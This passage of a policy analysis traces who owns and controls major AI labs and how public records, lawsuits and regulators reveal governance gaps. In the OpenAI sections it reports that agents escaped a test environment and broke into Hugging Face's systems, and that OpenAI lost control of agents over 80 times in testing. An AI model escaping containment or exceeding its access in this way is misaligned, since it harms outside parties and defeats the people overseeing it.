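1.92 ÷ 0.147 ≈ 13.1 billion shares in all, and 1.92 ÷ 0.339 ≈ 5.7 billion in Class N.

That leaves about 7.4 billion Class A shares, the kind the public can buy. Together they have 49.9% of the general vote. The seven founders' own Class A holdings, as Financial Express lists them, add up to 1.70 billion, or 23% of the class. So in addition to the 50.1% from Class F, the founders have up to

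23% × 49.9% ≈ 11.5%

of the vote, for a total of about 62%. This is an upper estimate, because their holdings include some options and other rights to future shares. Investors who bought stock in the offering got about 13% of Class A, which is 6.6% of the general vote. They have no vote at all on the four directors the trust elects.

The founders' economic interest is much smaller. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts it at about 10%. It is about 13% of the shares outstanding, so The Paypers' figure probably counts future shares in the total. Each founder owns less than 2%. A search for owners of more than 10% of Anthropic therefore finds Amazon and Google, who can't vote, but misses the founders and the trust, who choose the board.

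The filing doesn't list every owner either, because it can leave out investors with less than 5% unless they are selling shares. Amazon and Google are the only large outside holders it names, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Press reports put the venture firm ICONIQ Capital's stake at about $17 billion and Menlo Ventures' at about $14 billion. At a company worth $1.1 trillion, those stakes would be around 1.5% and 1.3%, so it's unlikely that another private investor is close to 10%.

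### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

In November 2023, while OpenAI's board was dismissing and reinstating Sam Altman, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He said no, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The published structure makes that assurance hard to accept today. The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. But it elects four of the seven directors, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive by majority vote. If those four refused to do so, the trust could replace them.

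The founders may be able to counter this. The commentator thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through another special class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters. An employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who joins a rival company loses their Class E stock, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

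If thezvi's reading is right, the people who could overrule the trust have changed since 2023. The earlier failsafe protected stockholders in general, while the new one depends on insiders. Amazon and Google can't use it, because Class N has no general votes. The trust is therefore better protected from Anthropic's largest investors than the critics feared, but less so from its management. A chart of Anthropic needs a line from the trust to the board labeled "elects and removes four of seven", and another from the founders and employees to the trust labeled "can overrule together".

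The founders' power can expire. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times. The employees would then lose their power to help overrule the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. An outside buyer who won every board election would need several years to replace the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

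Readers can check many of these terms in the filing's 33 exhibits, which include charters and bylaws (3.1 to 3.5), a stockholders' agreement, a list of subsidiaries (21.1), and the trust and founder agreements (99.1 and 99.2). The trust agreement, which critics had asked for since 2023, is now free to download. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including several conversion prices and the revenue targets attached to some of Google's funding.

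The exhibits also include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. A proxy gives someone a vote without ownership, so it's easy to miss in a list of shareholders. Financial Express notes that the figure for Amodei's shares includes those he votes by proxy. The effect is small, since his total is only about 1 million shares above the next founder's.

In October 2026 Anthropic proposed putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval (RTTNews, *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund*, 2026). The board could add 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. Despite its name, the fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns, so a chart should put it below Anthropic. Delaware doesn't let a company vote its own shares through a subsidiary, and thezvi reports that the fund would hold non-voting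 stock in any case.

Amazon and Google can also influence Anthropic without votes, and none of this measures that influence. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, regardless of how much it uses, according to reporting that thezvi quotes. Google can also make $30 billion of its promised funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Management is likely to listen to a supplier and lender of that size, even one that can't elect a director.

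### xAI from Nevada to SpaceX

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Nevada requires corporations to file the names of their directors and officers every year and LLCs to name their managers, and it puts this information online. The first filings named Musk as director and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, as secretary, but didn't name any shareholders.

Notices to the securities regulator added little about ownership. In December 2024, xAI reported on a Form D that it had sold $6 billion of shares to 97 investors. The form doesn't name the investors or show how much each one bought, so a single investor could have bought half of the shares.

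The most revealing document was an amendment to xAI's articles. xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, and Nevada requires such a company to state that status in its articles. In August 2025 CNBC reported, based on state records it had obtained, that xAI had ended the status by May 9, 2024, a change the company had not announced. The record had been public for 15 months by then, and during that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission.

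When xAI lost its benefit corporation status, its directors no longer had a duty to weigh a public purpose, but control of the company didn't change. A researcher who relied on xAI's original articles would have got the directors' duties wrong, which is a good reason to order a company's complete filing history rather than just its founding document.

In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, under a new parent called X.AI Holdings. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought that group in February 2026. Days before the deal was announced, Reuters reported that two companies had been formed in Nevada on January 21 to carry out a merger, and that the state's register listed SpaceX as a managing member of one of them, an LLC. Had the LLC been formed in Delaware, that state's free search would have shown only that it existed.

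Since then, who elects xAI's board has depended on who controls SpaceX. Some evidence of that was already public, because SpaceX needs licenses from the Federal Communications Commission for its satellites, and applicants must name anyone who owns 10% or more. According to those filings, Musk's trust held a little under half of the shares and nearly four fifths of the votes at the start of the 2020s. License applications are worth checking for any company in a regulated business, even if that business has nothing to do with AI.

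SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion and, according to The Tech Portal, eventually raised $85.7 billion. Musk holds a majority of the votes because some classes of shares carry more votes than others. The Straits Times contrasts his control with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven founders.

The listing made SpaceX much easier to study, but it made xAI harder to distinguish from the rest of the group. Nevada records listed xAI's own directors and officers when it was a separate company. Now that xAI is a subsidiary, SpaceX can replace any board it has at will, so the names on that board no longer show who makes the decisions. SpaceX's annual report will cover the whole group's finances and major risks, but SpaceX doesn't have to disclose who inside the company can delay a new version of Grok.

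### DeepSeek in the Chinese register

China's company register lists a limited liability company's shareholders and how much capital each has subscribed, which Delaware's does not. It is free to search but often doesn't work from abroad, and many researchers use commercial copies such as Qichacha or Tianyancha.

In early 2025 the register listed two owners of DeepSeek's main company in Hangzhou. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned 1% directly, and a partnership registered in Ningbo owned the other 99%. Liang had about 84% of the partnership. Multiplying along the path and adding his direct stake gives

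99% × 84% + 1% ≈ 84%.

The register didn't list High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang co-founded, as a direct shareholder of DeepSeek, though news articles often describe it as the owner. High-Flyer did pay for DeepSeek's early work. The register also lists a legal representative, the person who can sign for the company, and in 2025 this was Pei Tian. Someone used to US filings could mistake the legal representative for the owner.

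The 84% is an economic interest and doesn't prove control, so a researcher also has to look up the Ningbo partnership and trace its general partner. Liang's name appeared at each step, so the conclusion that he controlled DeepSeek was well supported at the time. The partnership agreement and any side contracts are private, as they would be in Delaware. If DeepSeek takes money from outside investors, the percentages will change, and a current figure will require a new extract.

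Chinese law and the Communist Party give officials ways to influence a private company without owning a share in it, so a shareholder register cannot measure their influence.

### Mistral in the French register

Mistral is a simplified joint-stock company (SAS), a form popular with French start-ups because shareholders can write most of the rules themselves. An SAS must have a president but doesn't need a board. Its articles of association, which anyone can download for free from the national business register, set out how it chooses its managers and what rights each class of shares has.

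The articles name the founding shareholders but don't track later transfers, which go into a private share ledger. However, when a French company issues new shares to particular investors, it often names them in the shareholders' resolution, which it files with the register. Reading every resolution in order can show who bought shares in each round, but not later sales between shareholders. Investors in an SAS also usually sign a shareholders' agreement, which stays private and can determine who has a say in appointments.

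France has a register of beneficial owners too. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2022 against open public access to such registers, and in 2024 France restricted access to its own to people with a legitimate interest, who can include journalists. The threshold for being listed as an owner is 25% of the shares or votes. When nobody reaches it, the company enters its legal representative instead, so a founder's name there wouldn't prove that he owned a quarter of Mistral.

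The best evidence of a large stake comes from an investor. ASML, a listed Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines, announced in September 2025 that it was putting €1.3 billion into Mistral for about 11%. That matches Mistral's €11.7 billion valuation after the round (1.3 ÷ 11.7 ≈ 11.1%). ASML also got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which it described as advisory. A chart should distinguish this from a seat on a board that can dismiss the chief executive.

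When ASML calculated its stake in Mistral, it included all the shares Mistral might have to issue, such as those for employee options, so its portion of the existing shares was probably somewhat higher. Any later funding round that ASML didn't join would have reduced that portion.

### Two labs with almost no record

Safe Superintelligence has raised about $3 billion and has not released a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In July 2025 Sutskever announced that Gross had left and that he himself was now chief executive. The company hasn't published a list of its directors or owners. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested, but neither disclosed what percentage it owns.

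Its Delaware certificate should at least contain the share classes and any special right to elect directors. The company also has an office in Tel Aviv. If an Israeli subsidiary runs that office, Israel's company registrar will sell an extract naming the subsidiary's shareholder for a few dollars, but that shareholder is probably the US parent. Even New York's new disclosure rule probably wouldn't cover a lab like this, because a company without a product is unlikely to reach the revenue threshold.

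Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. According to press reports, her vote on the board equals the votes of all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board of five, she would have five of the nine votes, enough to win every time. The reports also say that the founders' shares carry 100 times the normal votes and that the other founders had let her cast theirs.

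Delaware allows a company to give one director more votes than the others only through its certificate of incorporation, so if the press reports are right, the certificate will contain such a clause. If it doesn't, either the reports are wrong or she has a weaker arrangement. But an agreement that lets her vote the other founders' shares could remain private.

Albania, where Murati was born, also owns a stake in Thinking Machines. It amended its state budget in 2025 to invest $10 million, which bought less than 0.1% of the company. The stake is far too small to affect control of the lab, but it is one of the few that an official document confirms.

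### Alphabet, Meta and the limits of listed-company disclosure

Alphabet and Meta publish a free proxy statement before each annual meeting that lists their directors and their large owners' shares and votes. No private lab publishes anything comparable. At Meta, Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he has about 60% of the votes and can elect the whole board.

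At Alphabet, Page and Brin each have about a quarter of the votes, again through shares with ten votes each. Neither owns 10% of the company by value. Large index funds own more of Alphabet than either founder but have far fewer votes. Anyone who applies a 10% test to Alphabet has to specify value or votes, because nobody seems to hold 10% by value.

Listed companies are much less open about how authority works inside them. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with its own research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Alphabet's recent annual reports have listed only a handful of subsidiaries, and DeepMind wasn't one of them. The UK register is more useful, because DeepMind Technologies Limited files the names of its directors there, along with accounts that identify Alphabet as its ultimate parent.

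Google DeepMind is a division that includes staff from several legal entities in several countries, and is distinct from the British company DeepMind Technologies Limited. Demis Hassabis leads the division and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The British company's directors have legal duties to that company, but those duties give them no authority over a model that Google LLC releases in California.

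DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. If the founders had succeeded, the new entity would probably have had to file its own articles, which might have shown the public who could overrule whom. A chart can trace control from Page and Brin through Alphabet to Google with great confidence, but no public filing shows whether Hassabis could stop a release that Pichai wanted.

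## When a gap in the chain weakens oversight

When a fact is missing from the public record, such as who at Google could stop the release of a model, oversight is weaker only if somebody would act differently if they knew it. In disputes over the legal duties of OpenAI's charity, the power to halt a model, and the private investments of the people in charge, OpenAI's critics have tried to show that somebody would act differently.

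### Enforcing the charity's purpose

A member of the public generally can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. The state attorney general does that on the public's behalf. Two attorneys general have this role for OpenAI, Delaware's because the charity is a Delaware corporation and California's because the charity holds its assets there. In 2025, the California attorney general's office denied Musk's request for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name.

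That April, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued from this division of labor that an attorney general loses whatever power over the business the charity gives up. The attorney general can make the charity's directors pursue the mission, but those directors can make the business pursue it only as far as the charity controls the business. OpenAI was then planning to hand control to a PBC, whose directors would owe the public no duty that an elected official could enforce. Shareholders could sue the PBC's directors but would have a financial reason to push for more profit.

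OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 and announced that the charity would keep control. Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that control by a shareholder might not be enough. By default, a shareholder with most of the votes can elect directors and vote on major deals but can't manage the company. The directors it elects must still balance the mission against shareholders' returns. If the charity fired them for choosing profit, their replacements would have the same legal duty and might have to make the same choice.

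The coalition did not have the operating agreement of OpenAI's LLC. OpenAI had quoted the clause that put the mission ahead of profit, but not the list of the charity's management powers, so the coalition couldn't compare the old powers with the proposed ones and had to argue from Delaware's default rules.

OpenAI gave some of the missing detail in a May 15 letter to California, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The letter answered a different group's petition, *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, which asked the state to protect OpenAI's charitable assets as it had protected those of nonprofit health providers in the 1990s. In the opening summary, OpenAI promises only that the charity will "control" the PBC. Several pages later, OpenAI's lawyers specify that the charity will have the sole power to appoint directors, the power to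 remove them at any time for any reason, and a right to approve a sale or a change of mission. They also point out that the health care cases relied on a statute that doesn't apply to OpenAI. They decline to discuss the extent of the attorney general's authority, saying that OpenAI and the attorney general are cooperating.

States can sue the business directly, which is the best reply to the enforcement argument. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) named the charity, four companies below it and Altman himself. In November, California sued the charity and the PBC under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither of California's claims depends on whether the charity controls the business. Not For Private Gain had said that the attorneys general lacked direct authority over a PBC board that put profit first, unless criminal activity was involved. That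 exception was too narrow, since civil laws also cover some of what such a board might do.

But a state using those laws has to prove deception, unlawful conduct or a nuisance, usually after something has gone wrong. Charity law lets the state ask whether the directors are pursuing the mission. California's suit is also at an early stage. No court had ruled on its claims when International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described them.

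Lawsuits need the names of companies too. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 such incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

and each further company found responsible would add $200,000. (A court could count quite differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum.) An incomplete chart needn't sink such a case. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes 100 unnamed "Doe" defendants, placeholders that let the state add companies later. Florida had already named OpenAI OpCo, which is missing from the charity's Schedule R.

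The enforcement argument is therefore stronger for control than for publication. An attorney general who has the operating agreement has the same legal powers whether or not anyone else can read it. Publication matters most while a deal can still change. In a May 2025 letter, the coalition asked for the PBC's certificate to include a primary duty to the mission, and the final terms included a version of that duty for safety and security decisions. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the letter influenced the terms, but with more information the coalition could have made a more specific request.

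### Who may halt a model

Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members all sit on the charity's board. Under the agreements with California and Delaware, the committee oversees how the PBC handles safety in developing and deploying models. It has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security, and it may demand measures up to halting a release.

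A structure chart would show the power of OpenAI's safety committee as one line labeled "can halt releases". The terms of that power are in unpublished documents, including the contract that grants the approval right and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee may stop a training run or an internal test, or only a release.

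This question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were experimental, so a power limited to releases would not have helped. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI that September to disclose whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures, how it responded, and what staff and money it had. The coalition found no public evidence that the charity employed anyone to help its part-time directors with oversight.

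It also asked whether the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. A contract is easier to weaken quietly than a certificate, because its parties can amend it without filing anything in Delaware. Here the parties are the charity and the PBC, whose boards are nearly identical. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the charity's board in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the recapitalization. Nine of the charity's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

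The best public evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested the delay of a model twice, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. He was under oath and best placed to know, but he had an interest in describing his committee as effective. His testimony also doesn't settle what the contract would achieve if the PBC refused a request because, by his account, it never has. The public doesn't know when the committee asked for the delays, or why.

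Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the charity is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the charity as an overseer. That may read too much into his answer, since he was asked whether the charity employed safety researchers.

OpenAI's published policies don't make clear who decides whether a model is safe to release. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The version in force in September 2026 dated from April 2025, before the recapitalization, and didn't reflect the committee's power to halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety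 law (SB 53) and a European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, this policy leaves out the advisory group's role. That makes it less specific than the older policy about who decides, even though it is the one that carries a legal penalty, up to $1 million per violation under SB 53.

A defender of OpenAI could answer that outsiders should care whether the safeguards work, and can check this without knowing who holds which position. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the independent evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will test whether models could covertly work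 against their developers.

These evaluators may well find dangers that don't appear on a structure chart. But none of their announced tasks includes the power to stop a model, so someone inside OpenAI has to receive a bad result and act on it. If the committee has that job, its authority and resources still matter.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the committee's decisions private for a while. News of a delay could move a listed company's share price, and directors who expect that might hesitate to ask for a delay. This justifies publishing individual decisions late, but not withholding the rules that define what the committee may decide.

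### Investments in other companies

A person who runs a lab can use its money to help another company in which he owns shares. Directors with no stake in that company can stop him, but only if they know about his stake. The public can't easily check whether they knew, because the charity's Schedule L leaves out deals that the PBC makes itself.

The Midas Project took this concern to the IRS. It cited Altman's financial ties to the fusion company Helion, the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences and the payments company Stripe, all of which work with OpenAI, according to The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat*. It argued that these investments could earn him hundreds of millions of dollars. It also alleged that the charity often gave grants as credits for OpenAI's paid services, which would create customers for the business.

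Ties like these show an opportunity for misuse, but to show that a charity broke the tax rules, a complainant would normally need evidence of a particular benefit to an insider, such as a deal that favored him at the charity's expense. The claim about credits is easier to test, because Schedule I of Form 990 requires a charity to list noncash assistance separately from cash grants, describe it, and state how it was valued. Credits that the PBC gave away directly wouldn't appear there.

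The IRS had announced no action on the complaint by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that it took none, because federal law keeps examinations of individual organizations confidential and a complainant usually receives at most an acknowledgment.

OpenAI had answered a broader version of the tax argument in its letter to California. It wrote that a charity may benefit employees and investors while pursuing its mission, and that charities often control for-profit companies, as the Mozilla Foundation controls the maker of the Firefox browser. This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI's structure is improper in itself, but it doesn't address whether a particular deal with Helion would be improper.

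More evidence has come from Congress and the Musk trial. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that he had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion, in which he had put $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. OpenAI would have bought only

$500 million ÷ $35 billion ≈ 1.4%

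of the company, but the new price would have applied to everybody's shares. Helion's earlier value must have been below about $5.8 billion (35 ÷ 6). Someone with an invented stake of 10% would have gone from at most $580 million to about $3.5 billion, ignoring dilution. That is a gain on paper of at least $2.9 billion, nearly six times what OpenAI would have paid. The price in such a deal can therefore matter more to an insider than the amount invested. A proposal is not a completed deal, however, and the committee was asking questions rather than reporting findings.

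*OpenAI Report Card*, citing press reports and court papers, reports that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the recapitalization, when Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Under the agreements with the two states, the PBC's board decides for itself whether a tie compromises a director's independence.

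OpenAI would most likely argue that its board is the body that needs this information and can have it without making it public. The company told California that it had strengthened its conflict of interest policy after 2023. But the House committee wrote that OpenAI had disclosed no details of the audit committee that was supposed to review conflicts involving Altman, and asked for a briefing and the policies.

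Even a complete ownership chart of OpenAI would not show Altman's Helion shares, because they are a stake in a different company. A list of OpenAI's transactions with insiders would be more useful. A US company must include such a list in its prospectus when it goes public and update it every year afterwards. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) called on the securities regulator to make sure investors understand OpenAI's conflicts before they buy. Going public would probably do more to close this gap than any new ownership law.

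### What regulators can already see

How serious all these concerns are depends partly on what unpublished information officials can obtain. California investigated OpenAI's restructuring plans for a year and a half and negotiated extensively with the company, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). An official with subpoena power can read an operating agreement that the public has never seen. OpenAI's report to the state of more than 80 losses of control also reached a regulator before it reached the public.

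That access has limits. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office said in November 2026 that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about such incidents. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed that the company was secretive. He pointed to detailed technical and independent reports on the July incident and said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was open about that incident but slower to answer questions about others.

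Regulators can also miss things that later become public. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from the Musk trial. His office may have seen that evidence during its own investigation, but the coalition had no way to know because the file is private.

Most states don't supervise OpenAI's charity. Pennsylvania joined a group of attorneys general who demanded more transparency from the company after the July incident (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Until officials in states like Pennsylvania issue their own subpoenas, they depend on much the same records as everyone else.

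### The board dispute of November 2023

The hardest objection to control charts is that formal control didn't decide what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The charity's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left.

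People still disagree about why the staff backed him. The group that petitioned California in 2025 pointed to the employees' financial stakes, and OpenAI replied that there was "zero support" for that claim. When they backed him, employees were waiting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so they had a financial motive. That doesn't show it was their main one, since people can be loyal to a chief executive who is also making them rich.

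An accurate chart would have shown that the board could dismiss Altman, but not that the staff could leave together or that Microsoft could offer them jobs. Still, because the board had formal control, Altman's supporters had to persuade the directors to agree to his return, and the directors negotiated over who would replace them.

This objection weakens the argument about safety decisions most. Staff and investors could put the same pressure on a committee with a clear right to halt a model as they put on the old board, and publishing the committee's powers wouldn't remove that pressure. It weakens the enforcement argument less, because an attorney general doesn't need the staff's goodwill to bring a case.

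The dispute also supports the argument about conflicts of interest. The House committee cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the directors asked Altman to step down partly because they knew so little about his personal investments. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said he hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. If these accounts are right, even the directors at the top of the control chain lacked ownership information they needed to do their job.

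### Privacy and the subpoenas to critics

Owners have legitimate reasons to stay out of public view. A list of employees' holdings reveals what they earn, and a list of investors' stakes can reveal their strategy to competitors. Wealthy individuals also worry about fraud and extortion. These concerns justify leaving out small holders and prices, but not hiding who can appoint a lab's directors, because that right usually belongs to a company, a trust or a founder whose role is already known. Before going public, Anthropic published its trust agreement with the commercial terms blacked out, which shows that a lab can disclose who appoints its directors without disclosing those terms.

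OpenAI has itself demanded private information from its critics. During the Musk case, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, for internal communications about their organizing and funding, and looked for ties to Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Advocates told the Chronicle they saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's advisory commission on philanthropy, called them "distressing".

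OpenAI didn't answer the Chronicle's questions. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had defended the subpoenas on X in October 2025. He wrote that some groups had opposed the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with its competitors. A court may have good reason to consider such ties when deciding how far to trust a group that takes a position in a case. But requests about a group's funding and organizing in general go well beyond Musk, and the Midas Project had already publicly denied that he supported it.

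Kwon's reasoning resembles that of OpenAI's critics, who also suspect that undisclosed backers can steer an organization, but OpenAI has far more resources than its critics do. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes Johnston as the Midas Project's only employee. A legal demand that OpenAI's lawyers can prepare in an afternoon could take up weeks of his time. Volunteers and small nonprofits have done much of the work of reconstructing OpenAI's structure, so anything that makes criticism harder also reduces the information the public gets.

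### What each remedy would add

The main proposals for closing these gaps would supply different parts of a chart.

| Remedy | Link it would supply | What could stay hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing charters, trust agreements and operating agreements | Who appoints, removes and overrules the managers of each entity | Names of ordinary owners, private voting agreements | Blacking out prices and other commercial terms |
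| Publishing a full list of subsidiaries | Missing companies, such as OpenAI OpCo on Schedule R | The terms on which a parent controls them | Very low, since the company needs the list anyway |
| A public register of owners | People behind holding companies and funds | Special voting and appointment rights | Owners' privacy, and staff to check the entries |
| Ownership questions when a lab registers | Large owners of the few labs covered | Appointment rights, unless the form asks about them | Low, with some loss of privacy |

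New York has chosen the last option and requires large private developers to name owners of 5% or more. If the rule had applied to OpenAI when its recapitalization closed, the list would have shown Microsoft at about 27% and the charity at 26%. Someone who read only the percentages would have concluded that Microsoft was the most powerful owner, although the charity alone appoints the board. The state would prevent this mistake if it also asked developers who can appoint or remove a majority of their directors, and under which document, and published the answers.

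California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law's $500 million revenue threshold counts a developer's revenue together with that of companies under common control with it, so a lab has to work out part of its own control chain to know whether the law covers it. The law doesn't require the lab to disclose that chain or its owners.

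The European Union's AI Act doesn't require companies to disclose their owners either. Its documentation rules for general-purpose models cover the model, its training and its intended uses, and registration of high-risk systems requires the provider's name and contact details. The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to addressing who may halt a model, because it calls for signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, for example to a committee of the board. Signatories give the fullest account of those arrangements to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

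A general register of owners, like the one under the Corporate Transparency Act, would be the most expensive remedy and would help least with these labs. A register limited to frontier developers would be much cheaper, but it would still miss OpenAI's Class N stock unless developers had to report appointment rights.

Courts and attorneys general can also obtain disclosure one company at a time. California is seeking injunctions and wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and a settlement could also require OpenAI to publish particular documents. The 2025 agreements set a precedent by requiring the PBC to report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission. This approach needs no new legislation, but it works only for a company that a state is already suing or negotiating with.

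For OpenAI, the most useful documents would be the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right and the current operating agreements of OpenAI Global and OpCo. The company could publish the clauses on control without the financial terms. It did something similar in 2019, when it quoted parts of its operating agreement to show that the mission came before investors' returns.
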